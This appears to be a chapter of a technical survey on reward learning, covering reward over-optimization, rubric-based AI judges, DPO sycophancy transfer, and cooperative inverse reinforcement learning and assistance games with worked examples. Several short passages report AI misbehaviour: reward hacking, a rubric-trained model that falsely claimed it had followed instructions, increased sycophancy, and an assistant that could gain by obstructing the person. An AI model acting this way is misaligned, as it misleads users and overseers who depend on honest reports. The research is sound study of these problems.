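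How far a developer can safely optimise depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for this and tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable improvement grows roughly with

√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift allowed, in nats. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 nats more drift, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 brings slightly less than going from 1,000 to 10,000 did. The form of the curve held even when random errors reversed about a third of the labels, though a plain logarithm fitted some of the data nearly as well. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a similar reweighting of existing answers, with no human raters.

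New comparisons help more if they cover what the model has recently learned to do. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the one before. Wang and colleagues instead checked a random share of answers against the gold score during training and penalized the model for any reward above that score. Checking 20% of answers with small penalties worked better than checking 2% with large ones.

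### Where the judgements come from now

For many tasks, developers no longer need a learned reward, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or check whether code passes its tests. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift towards rubrics, lists of written criteria that a language model checks one by one and combines into a score. Developers now use human comparisons alongside these two methods, and some rely on the comparisons more than others do.

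According to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped reward models that output a single number and need extensive human labelling. Simple rules and tests supply the rewards where answers are easy to check. For other tasks, the language model itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. The company still uses what it describes as a minimal set of human annotations.

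NVIDIA has kept a separate stage of RLHF. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a reward model on two human preference datasets and synthetic safety examples. The model writes out its reasoning before scoring two answers, which, according to the report, helps it generalise better and makes it harder to exploit than older reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later model trained in a similar way, with a 235-billion-parameter judge that compares every pair of answers to a prompt. The training also rewards good answers for being short, to counter growth in answer length.

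*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained using DPO without human judgments of which answer is better. It treats DPO mainly as a way to improve the model's abilities, and argues that the result depends on the gap in quality between the two answers. In about half of the pairs, 125,000, the answer counted as preferred comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the other from a model with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged most of the other pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model trained on pairs in which the larger model's answer counts as the preferred one.

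Such labels are cheap, but training on them also passes on the larger model's habits. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO as before, and later training with checkable rewards did not reverse the increase. Pairs made from a larger and a smaller model caused more of the increase than pairs judged by the GPT model.

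All these reports come from developers who publish their models' weights, so practice at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google may differ. The reports do show that developers can now train a capable chatbot without having people compare tens of thousands of answers for each new model, though people still supply many of the preferences the judges learn from.

Language models can also learn to exploit rubrics. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a language model trained with the rubric-based reward model that best predicted preferences between pairs of answers simply claimed to have followed the instructions. It did worse on a test of instruction-following than before training. Researchers often look for such exploits with a second, stronger AI judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks how far the training judge's scores diverge from those of a judge from another model family, but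 notes that the second judge's scores aren't ground truth either.

People therefore also have to check the AI judges. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, collected human verdicts on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks and compared them with those of several AI judges. Their own judge, using an inexpensive model, scored 0.864 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. It performed about as well as the best existing judge and cost a fifth as much. A model in training will still learn to exploit whichever of the remaining errors raise its reward.

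## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: the game and a worked example

The methods described so far mostly ask people to judge what a machine has done. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan at the University of California, Berkeley, also wanted to account for what people do when they know that a machine is learning from them. They found two flaws in a simple plan for a helpful robot, in which the robot infers a person's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and then acts to maximise it.

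### Wanting coffee and teaching coffee

One flaw is that the robot adopts the person's goals as its own. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. The designer can easily fix this by giving the robot one permanent goal, to maximise reward for the person. The robot then uses what it learns about the person only to pursue that goal.

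The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if the robot weren't there, but watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor lesson. It doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if somebody has left the pot on the hot plate. A good teacher would point these things out, and the robot might ask what a button is for or make a few bad cups under supervision. IRL has no place for any of this, or for spoken instructions. As Hadfield-Menell told Filan, a person can't use language to describe a goal to an IRL system, only to show it how they would like it to talk.

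A designer can't correct this by looking at only the person or only the robot, because the best way for the person to teach and the best way for the robot to learn depend on each other. CIRL therefore treats the two as players in one game.

### The parts of the game

A CIRL game has eight parts. The last column of the table shows each one in an example from the 2016 paper, in which a robot helps someone make office supplies.

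| Part | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | the paperclips and staples made so far, and the round |
| The person's actions | Aᴴ | make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| The robot's actions | Aᴿ | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| Transition rule | T(s′ given s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | new items add to the stock |
| Possible reward parameters | Θ | any number θ from 0 to 1 |
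| Shared reward | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
| Prior | P₀(s, θ) | no stock, and every θ equally likely |
| Discount factor | γ | 1, so later rewards count in full |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. Only the person sees θ, but both players know the prior. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The state then changes according to T, and both players receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). This reward counts towards the robot's success, but the robot never sees its value, which could reveal θ.

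The person's and the robot's policies can both depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the person's can depend on θ. The value of a pair of policies is their average return when θ is drawn from the prior, and the best pair has the highest value.

This definition doesn't require the person to teach or the robot to learn. They do so when it increases their shared reward, because a robot that knows more about θ can get more reward for both of them. An earlier model of assistance, by Alan Fern and colleagues, also had a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the robot's environment, so the person had no reason to teach.

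The game also differs from the one economists study between an employer and an employee. The employee has other interests, so the employer has to design pay that takes them into account. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay by Russell, points out that a robot has no interests of its own. In CIRL, only uncertainty about θ keeps the robot from taking the right action.

Researchers now call the wider family of such games "assistance games", and CIRL is the simplest case. Another game in the family models whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis, and that building current systems this way would not by itself make advanced AI much safer.

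### Paperclips and staples

In the office-supply game, the person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes many more by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this kind of game an apprenticeship, with a learning phase and a deployment phase.

The robot's move is the simpler one to work out. It will learn nothing more about θ, so it should choose the action with the highest average reward under its posterior. The reward here is a straight-line function of θ, so the average depends only on the mean of the posterior, m:

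90 staples: 90·(1 − m)

50 of each: 50

90 paperclips: 90·m

The robot should make 50 of each when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of whichever item seems more valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy in the deployment phase of any apprenticeship maximises the mean reward function.

An IRL robot assumes *demonstration by expert*, in which the person takes the highest immediate reward and ignores the effect on the robot. Such a person makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

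Suppose θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51.

| The person makes | Reward now | The robot then makes | Reward from the robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

Making two staples is the efficient choice, but it makes a mild preference look like a strong one. The person can instead give an *instructive demonstration* by making one of each, which gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.10 later.

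To find all the values of θ for which it pays to teach in this way, add up what the two players make. The person is in effect choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips, which are worth 92·(1 − θ), 51 and 92·θ. The first two are equal when

92·(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

and the last two when

92·θ = 51, so θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554

Between these thresholds, the person should make one of each. This example proves the paper's third theorem, that in some games the person's best response to an IRL robot differs from the behaviour that IRL assumes. The paper states the thresholds without deriving them, and the derivation above follows Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

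Once the person teaches, the robot could revise its assumptions. It would infer from one of each that θ is between the thresholds, with a mean of 0.5, and from two staples that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22. Its best replies would still be 50 of each and 90 staples, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This makes their pair of policies a Nash equilibrium.

Averaged over all values of θ, the total is 69 with the efficient demonstration and about 69.27 with the instructive one. It would be 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start. Teaching therefore achieves about 98% of the possible gain from perfect information, but that gain is only 0.4% of the total. All of it comes from people who value the two items almost equally, who make up about 11% of cases. The example shows that a rational person may depart from IRL's assumption, but a game with two moves can't show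 how much this matters in practice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach. But teaching takes more thought, because in this game the person has to work out the thresholds and know how the robot will interpret each demonstration. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* suggests that for more complicated robots, people may find it easier to do the task well than to teach it in the best way.

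### One planner for two players

A longer game has too many pairs of policies to compare one by one. In general, planning for two players who share a goal but have private information is very hard, because each has to consider what the other has seen and believes. The computing time can grow doubly exponentially. CIRL games are easier because θ is the only private information, and the person knows it from the start.

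Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker. They borrow the method from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), a paper by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, and so does not see θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule:

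δ: Θ → Aᴴ

The rule lists what to do for every possible θ. For example, it might be "two staples if θ is below 41/92, two paperclips if it is above 51/92, otherwise one of each". The person takes the action listed for their own θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from that action.

The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. Each state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| states, where |S| is the number of world states and |Θ| is the number of possible parameters. The paper's first theorem is that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same return.

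The proof in Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that the coordinator and the two players can imitate each other. Both players have seen everything the coordinator has, so they can work out its instructions and follow them. The coordinator can take any policy of the person's and write down what that policy would do next for each θ. The coordinator's best plan is therefore also the best plan for the two players.

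The reduction also shows how much the robot has to remember. Let b(θ) be the robot's probability for θ, which here means its belief. After the person acts, Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(aᴴ given s, b, θ)

When the person follows a fixed rule, this simply rules out every θ for which the rule prescribes a different action, and rescales the rest. Past events can affect future rewards only through the state they have left the world in and through what they have revealed about θ. Both players can see the state, and b contains the rest. If two histories end in the same state with the same belief, every plan from there on has the same average return after either of them. There is therefore a best pair of policies of the form

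robot: πᴿ(s, b)

person: πᴴ(s, b, θ)

The person's policy depends on the robot's belief because the person needs to know what the robot still has to learn. The person has seen everything the robot has seen, so they can work out its belief, but only if they know its prior and how it updates. Someone who has just bought a robot probably wouldn't know these things.

The planning problem is still hard because the coordinator has to choose among so many rules. With |Aᴴ| actions for the person and |Aᴿ| for the robot, it has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| possible instructions at each step. If θ in the office-supply game could take only the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, there would be about 10⁴⁸ rules for the person. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that exact methods take exponentially longer as the number of actions grows, so the reduction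 alone can solve only very small games. Later algorithms, such as the one in *AssistanceZero* (2025), handle much larger ones.

### Coordination without a coordinator

The reduction finds the best that two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ. Real households have no coordinator to arrange this. A designer can program the robot to follow its half of the plan but can't program the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how two independent players would reach an equilibrium.

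Suppose the person and the robot in the office-supply game use a reversed code, in which two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". A person who cares only about paperclips makes two staples, and the robot makes 90 paperclips. They get 90 paperclips instead of the 92 they would get with the ordinary code, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this too is an equilibrium. The outcome is much worse if the person uses the ordinary code and the robot uses the reversed one. The person then makes two paperclips and the robot makes 90 staples, so they get only two paperclips.

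Hadfield-Menell's thesis proves the general point with a robot that may later have to cross lava. The person is equally likely to like or dislike lava, and gives a demonstration in which lava makes no difference and several routes are equally good. If the person picks one of these routes at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If both take one route to mean that lava is good and another to mean that it is bad, the robot always chooses correctly, and the person loses nothing by signalling. But the opposite code works just as well, so knowing that the other player will follow a best plan doesn't tell either player which code to expect.

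*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a situation in which the task itself suggests a code. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, then the robot places the other.

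An IRL robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. A lone builder of A has to place the next block at the side. A lone builder of B could start with either position, and so would choose the side half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this comes to one third. The robot still assigns B the higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes B. Someone who wants A can't prevent this, because a block on top would be even stronger evidence for B. The formula already assumes a perfectly rational builder, so the robot can't solve the problem by assuming the person is more rational.

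Now suppose that the person knows how the IRL robot reasons, and that the robot occasionally places its block at random. Someone who wants B does slightly better by starting on top, because the robot then knows that the goal is B. Someone who wants A does slightly better by starting at the side, which leaves a chance of getting A. A robot that expects this reasoning can take a block at the side to mean A, whatever its initial probability. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning is enough to reach an optimal equilibrium if every goal ends up with its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward.

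The office-supply game doesn't meet these conditions, since someone with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to send the right signal, and three actions can't distinguish every θ. The proof also assumes a person who makes almost no mistakes and thinks through how the robot will respond.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, let the players learn to coordinate over many rounds. The person's θ can change from round to round. Unlike the robot in CIRL, the assistant sees the reward after each round. Each player learns separately. The person's algorithm works out what a central planner would do and rarely changes its policy, which gives the assistant's algorithm time to adapt.

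Over many rounds, these two algorithms earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

The pair learn faster if they agree in advance on a code that lets the person signal, through a sequence of actions, which policy the assistant should switch to. When they play 10,000 times as many rounds, the average shortfall from the guaranteed share falls by a factor of roughly 100 with the code, compared with roughly 10 without it. In either case the person has to follow the prescribed algorithm, so the result shows that two separate learners can come to coordinate, but not that people would do their part without being told how.

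### Teaching a robot to navigate

In their 2016 experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided the coordination problem by having the robot always use ordinary IRL and varying only the demonstrations. A program simulated the person and was given the exact value of θ.

The setting was a grid where the value of each square depended on how close it was to each of 3 or 10 known points. These measures of closeness are called features, and θ contained a weight between −1 and 1 for each. The simulated person steered first, starting from the middle of the map, while the robot watched. Halfway through the run, the robot began steering by itself.

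The efficient demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. The instructive demonstrator chose the run with the highest value of

θ·φ(run) − η·‖φ_θ − φ(run)‖²

Here φ(run) is the list of feature totals along the run, and θ·φ(run) is the return. φ_θ is the list of totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with parameters θ. The second term therefore penalises runs that would give the robot a false impression, and η sets the size of the penalty. With η = 0, the rule gives the efficient demonstration.

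This works because the IRL robot tries to reproduce the feature totals it has seen. In one example with two good areas, the instructive demonstrator visited both, and the robot's estimate of the reward function came much closer to the true one.

The researchers drew 500 random reward parameters for each number of features and tested both demonstrators on all of them. They measured regret, the return the robot lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value.

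| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Squared error in the estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | efficient | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | efficient | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations reduced regret by 98% with 3 features and by 73% with 10. With 10 features, they hardly improved the robot's estimate of θ, but the robot lost far less return. It can apparently get many of the weights wrong and still head for the right places.

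These gains are much larger than in the office-supply game, but the demonstrator had advantages that a person wouldn't have. It knew that the robot matched feature totals, could calculate what the robot would expect to see, and used a value of η that the researchers had tuned beforehand. The experiment therefore shows how much a robot could gain from a skilled teacher, but not what happens when a robot mistakes an ordinary demonstration for a lesson. Later studies tested whether people teach this way.

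Hadfield-Menell reports that regret under instructive demonstrations also depended on the rationality parameter β that the robot assumed for the demonstrator, and was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot with β = 0 expects random behaviour and learns nothing from what it sees. A robot with a very large β expects flawless behaviour, but many different reward functions lead to the same flawless behaviour, so the demonstrator cannot show the robot which one is correct. With a moderate β, the robot can treat a detour to the second-best area as a sign that this area has some value, even though a perfectly efficient person would never have gone there.

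## Assistance games: learning what a person wants while helping

A robot that doesn't know which pie someone wants can find out before it starts baking or while it bakes. Developers take the first approach when they fit a reward model to comparisons and then optimise a chatbot against it. Assistance games, which include CIRL, allow the second approach. Only the person knows θ, which represents what they want, but the robot can start helping before it has worked θ out.

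Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for the second course in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Shah explained the argument in a TalkRL podcast interview. In a reward-learning system, one module interacts with the person to estimate θ, and another uses this estimate to choose actions that maximise reward. In an assistance game, a single planner does both jobs.

### A pie for Alice

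In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three.

Suppose it is five o'clock, and Alice will be home at six and would like to eat at seven. The crust takes an hour to make, and filling and baking the pie takes another. The right pie is worth 10 to her and a wrong one 4. Each hour of delay lowers the value by 3, and having to answer a question lowers it by 0.5. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to Alice wanting apple, 0.3 to blueberry and 0.2 to cherry.

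| Plan | Pie ready at | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess apple and bake at once | 7 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then bake | 8 | 10 − 0.5 − 3 = 6.5 |
| Make the crust, ask at six, then add the filling | 7 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |

The last plan delays only the step that depends on the person's answer, so a robot that has to finish learning before it acts can't follow it. To find this plan, a robot has to expect an answer it doesn't have yet, so asking must be one of the actions it can include in its plans.

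The same planner can also work out which questions are worth asking. Shah imagines a new household robot whose learning module only tries to learn θ. It begins sensibly by asking when Alice likes to have dinner, but then asks what colour she would paint the house and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars, because all of this is part of her reward function. If three hiding places are equally likely, her answer gives 1.58 bits of information, against 1.49 bits for the filling, so a robot that chose questions only by information gained would ask about the hiding place first. A robot in an assistance game compares what it would achieve with and without the answer. Knowing the filling raises the value of the pie from 7 to 10, while the hiding place affects nothing the robot is likely to do. Akrour's APRIL already chose its questions by how much they would improve the resulting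 behaviour, so this benefit doesn't require an assistance game.

Alice may also answer without being asked. Suppose she comes home and takes apples out of the fridge, and the robot assumes she would do this with a probability of 0.8 if she wanted apple pie and 0.05 if she wanted another. By Bayes' rule, the probability of apple rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

An apple pie is now worth about 9.6 on average, slightly more than the 9.5 the robot would get by asking, so it starts slicing. A robot that learned by IRL could also watch Alice in the kitchen, but it would have to watch her bake a whole pie before it could help with the next one.

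Shah and colleagues showed that the two designs are equivalent when all communication happens before the robot acts. An assistance robot can always choose to learn first, so it should never do worse than a reward-learning robot, provided that it plans perfectly and its human model is correct. Shah told TalkRL that the paper deliberately considered only perfect planners, and asked whether people would want their behaviour, not how to build them. Shah also pointed out that the distinction is about what a system does, not how developers train it, so a chatbot trained on comparisons could still learn to ask about the filling at the right moment.

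### A person who teaches and a robot that expects it

Perfect planning is hard here because the best action for each player depends on how the other will interpret it. The robot has beliefs about what the person wants, the person has beliefs about the robot's beliefs, and so on without end. The original solution to CIRL avoids this regress by assuming that both players are perfectly rational and agree on their policies in advance. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced these assumptions with a model from psychological research on teaching.

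In their game, the person sees the robot's move before choosing an action, because people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving. The person then follows the noisy-choice rule:

P(aᴴ) ∝ exp( β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) )

Here Q is the return the pair can expect if the person takes action aᴴ and the robot aᴿ, given the state s and the robot's belief b. It includes the rewards from the robot's later actions, so an action that corrects a mistaken belief has a higher Q than one that leaves it uncorrected. The person therefore teaches the robot only as much as helps with the meal. The robot uses the same formula in Bayes' rule to interpret the person's action. Q depends on how the robot interprets actions, and the interpretation depends on Q, so a program has to find values of Q and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. It starts at the last step, when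 the person can no longer influence the robot, and works backwards.

Fisac and colleagues tried this in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen where spinach, tomatoes and bread can be in 18 combinations of states, such as absent, chopped or toasted. Only the robot can purée or toast, and the person and robot are rewarded only if they make the dish the person wants. In one game, the person wants tomato soup but the robot believes the goal is salad. The person waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. An IRL robot still believes the goal is salad, but a robot that expects to be taught infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it makes soup.

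With four recipes and no initial preference among them, the pair made the right dish this often:

| Simulated person | Person works as if alone, robot uses IRL | Person teaches, robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Very erratic (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

When the person's actions are nearly random, the robot can't learn much from teaching. In the other rows, a somewhat erratic teacher does about as well as or better than a flawless cook who ignores the robot. However, the simulated people followed exactly the model that the robot assumed. The person and the robot also both changed from one column to the next, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

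### A cheaper way to plan

The coordinator in the CIRL paper must choose among all possible rules for the person to follow, and most of them are absurd. In a cooking game, for example, someone who wants soup would make the wrong ingredients under many of the rules.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Dhruv Malik, Malayandi Palaniappan and colleagues found that a planner can skip nearly all of them. It works backwards from the end of the game, so when it evaluates a plan for the robot, it already knows how the robot would respond to anything the person might do, and what the response would be worth for each θ. It can therefore look up the person's best action directly:

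value(plan; s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of value(the rest of the plan after aᴴ; s′, θ)

where s′ is the next state. This leaves only the robot's own actions to choose from. Malik and colleagues proved that the shortcut still finds the best plan. To allow for imperfect people, the planner can replace the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by how likely each is under the noisy-choice rule or any other rule based on the actions' values.

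In a cooking game with two ingredients, the old method took 4.4 seconds to plan for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and it ran out of memory with four. The new method took 0.07 seconds for two recipes, 0.11 seconds for three, and 0.31 seconds for six. Combined with approximate search, it solved a game with about 10¹⁰ states.

In some solutions, the person subtly teaches the robot which dish they want. A sandwich needs meat and two portions of bread, while soup needs meat, one portion of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because bread would fit either dish. The robot infers from the pause that the person wants a sandwich. In games with three ingredients, this person and robot always made the right dish, while a pair that used inverse reinforcement learning failed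 up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues also had 12 people play two-step games of this kind. They told the participants which of two virtual robots was designed to expect teaching and which was designed only to observe. Ten of the 12 preferred the robot designed to expect teaching, but it made the right dish clearly more often than the other only when there were five possible recipes. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one had tried to rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible with both. This suggests that people may teach without being asked, though ten of the participants had technical backgrounds and a two-step game gives people little chance to forget to teach.

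### A house in Minecraft

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, used neural networks to play both the person and the assistant in a grid world, where only the simulated person knew which kind of object to collect. In one version, the assistant ended up earning nearly all the reward. Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals, but real people's goals aren't limited to such a short list.

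Cassidy Laidlaw, Eli Bronstein and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell and Dragan, raised the number to over 10⁴⁰⁰ in *AssistanceZero* (2025). In their game, an assistant helps a person build a house in a simulated version of Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. At each of up to 1,500 steps, a player can move, place a block, break one, or do nothing. The parameter θ is the complete plan of the house, which the person sees as a transparent overlay and the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. The two players can't talk, so the assistant has to learn the plan from what the person builds and breaks.

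The houses came from an earlier study in which people built whatever they liked. The designs have enough in common for an assistant to guess much of what a person wants. For example, it can dig out a foundation once the person has marked the outline, but it needs to know much more before it can add the decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a simulated person as the partner. Early in training, almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, and the shared reward also rose and fell with the partner's actions, so the assistant learned to build nothing. After much tuning, the best version built 7% of the house. The tuning included rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could then gain by keeping the person from working.

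### Planning with a guess about the goal

AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules of the game, so it can work out where each move leads and who wins. In an assistance game, what happens next depends on the person, and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs, which estimate

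- how promising each of the assistant's actions is,
- how much reward is still to come,
- which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house, and
- what the person will do next.

To choose an action, the program simulates many possible futures. In each one, it picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have done well so far or that look promising but have rarely been tried. It then draws an action for the person from the network's predictions and calculates the average reward over the possible houses. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 at some position, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If the probability is below 0.5, placing the block loses points on average, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the person's actions make the goal clearer, as the robot with the pie crust did.

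After each batch of games, the program trains the network to predict the choices the search made, the rewards that followed, the house and the partner's actions. The house predictions tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so the researchers added a penalty for changing these predictions too quickly. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%.

Across 1,000 houses that the assistant had not seen in training, the simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 placements and removals. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80%, and the person needed only 158 placements and removals. The assistant did just as well when it used the network's suggested action without searching, so the search mattered mainly during training.

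### What the assistant assumes about people

The strongest objection to such results is that the assistant has learned to help a simulated person and may fail with a real one. In an assistance game, the robot uses its model of the human both to interpret what people do and to plan around what they will do next. Suppose Alice often eats an apple after work, so she takes apples out 40% of the time when she wants a different pie. Seeing the apples should then raise the probability that she wants apple pie only to 0.67. At that probability, making an apple pie is worth 8 and asking her is worth 9.5, so the robot should ask. But a robot whose model leaves out this habit still puts the probability at 0.94 and never asks.

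Malik and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when a robot has the wrong model of the person it is helping. When the simulated person taught the robot, the pair made the right dish over 90% of the time on average, across all the models the robot was given and whether or not the person was fully rational. When the person worked as if alone, success fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if the person was also erratic. In these small games, the person's teaching mattered more than the accuracy of the robot's assumptions.

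*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes a harder case, in which the simulated person is still learning which of several options is best by trying them. An assistant with the correct model of this learning improved the results of all four imperfect learners in the experiment. An assistant that assumed the person already knew the best option and made only occasional mistakes could do worse than no assistant. One remedy is to infer the person's biases along with what they want, as the assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) does while giving advice instead of taking over.

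For the Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of human players. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. Two models learned to build houses by reinforcement learning, without human data. Three imitated the recordings, and three combined this imitation with a search for actions that earn reward, a method called piKL. The table compares people, the two reinforcement learning models, the best imitation model, and the piKL model based on it.

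| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational (PPO) | 12.2 | 99% |
| Near-optimal (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational builder, which is close to the Boltzmann model that much of this field relies on, was the worst at predicting people. It was far too fast and efficient. The imitators predicted single actions well, but their small errors added up over a long session and they fell behind.

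The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL partners generally did best, and those trained with the two reinforcement-learning builders did worst. The choice of human model therefore makes a large difference, and a few hours of recordings can be more useful than assuming that people are rational. But testing assistants with simulated partners is only a partial test, since six of the eight models were based on the same five people.

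### Sixteen people and four ways to build

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their assistant with two that resemble current AI products. One learned to predict a builder's next action and acted only when it was confident, much like code autocomplete. The other started from that model and learned to imitate the experienced human assistant in the recordings, as chatbots learn to imitate written answers before any reinforcement learning. All three assistants worked with the piKL partner.

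| Assistant | Placements and removals by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation of a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

The imitating assistant had only nine sessions to learn from, which may partly explain why it did poorly. The researchers did not test the full method used for chatbots, which includes fitting a reward model to comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assistance game beats a learned reward model. They did not test it because more than half of an assistant's actions are steps, and they saw no good way for people to judge whether a step to the left was better than a step up.

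Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order and without knowing which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and the human player at 4.0.

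Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This behavior follows from the game, because breaking a block is evidence about what the person wants for the whole row, and nobody had to program it.

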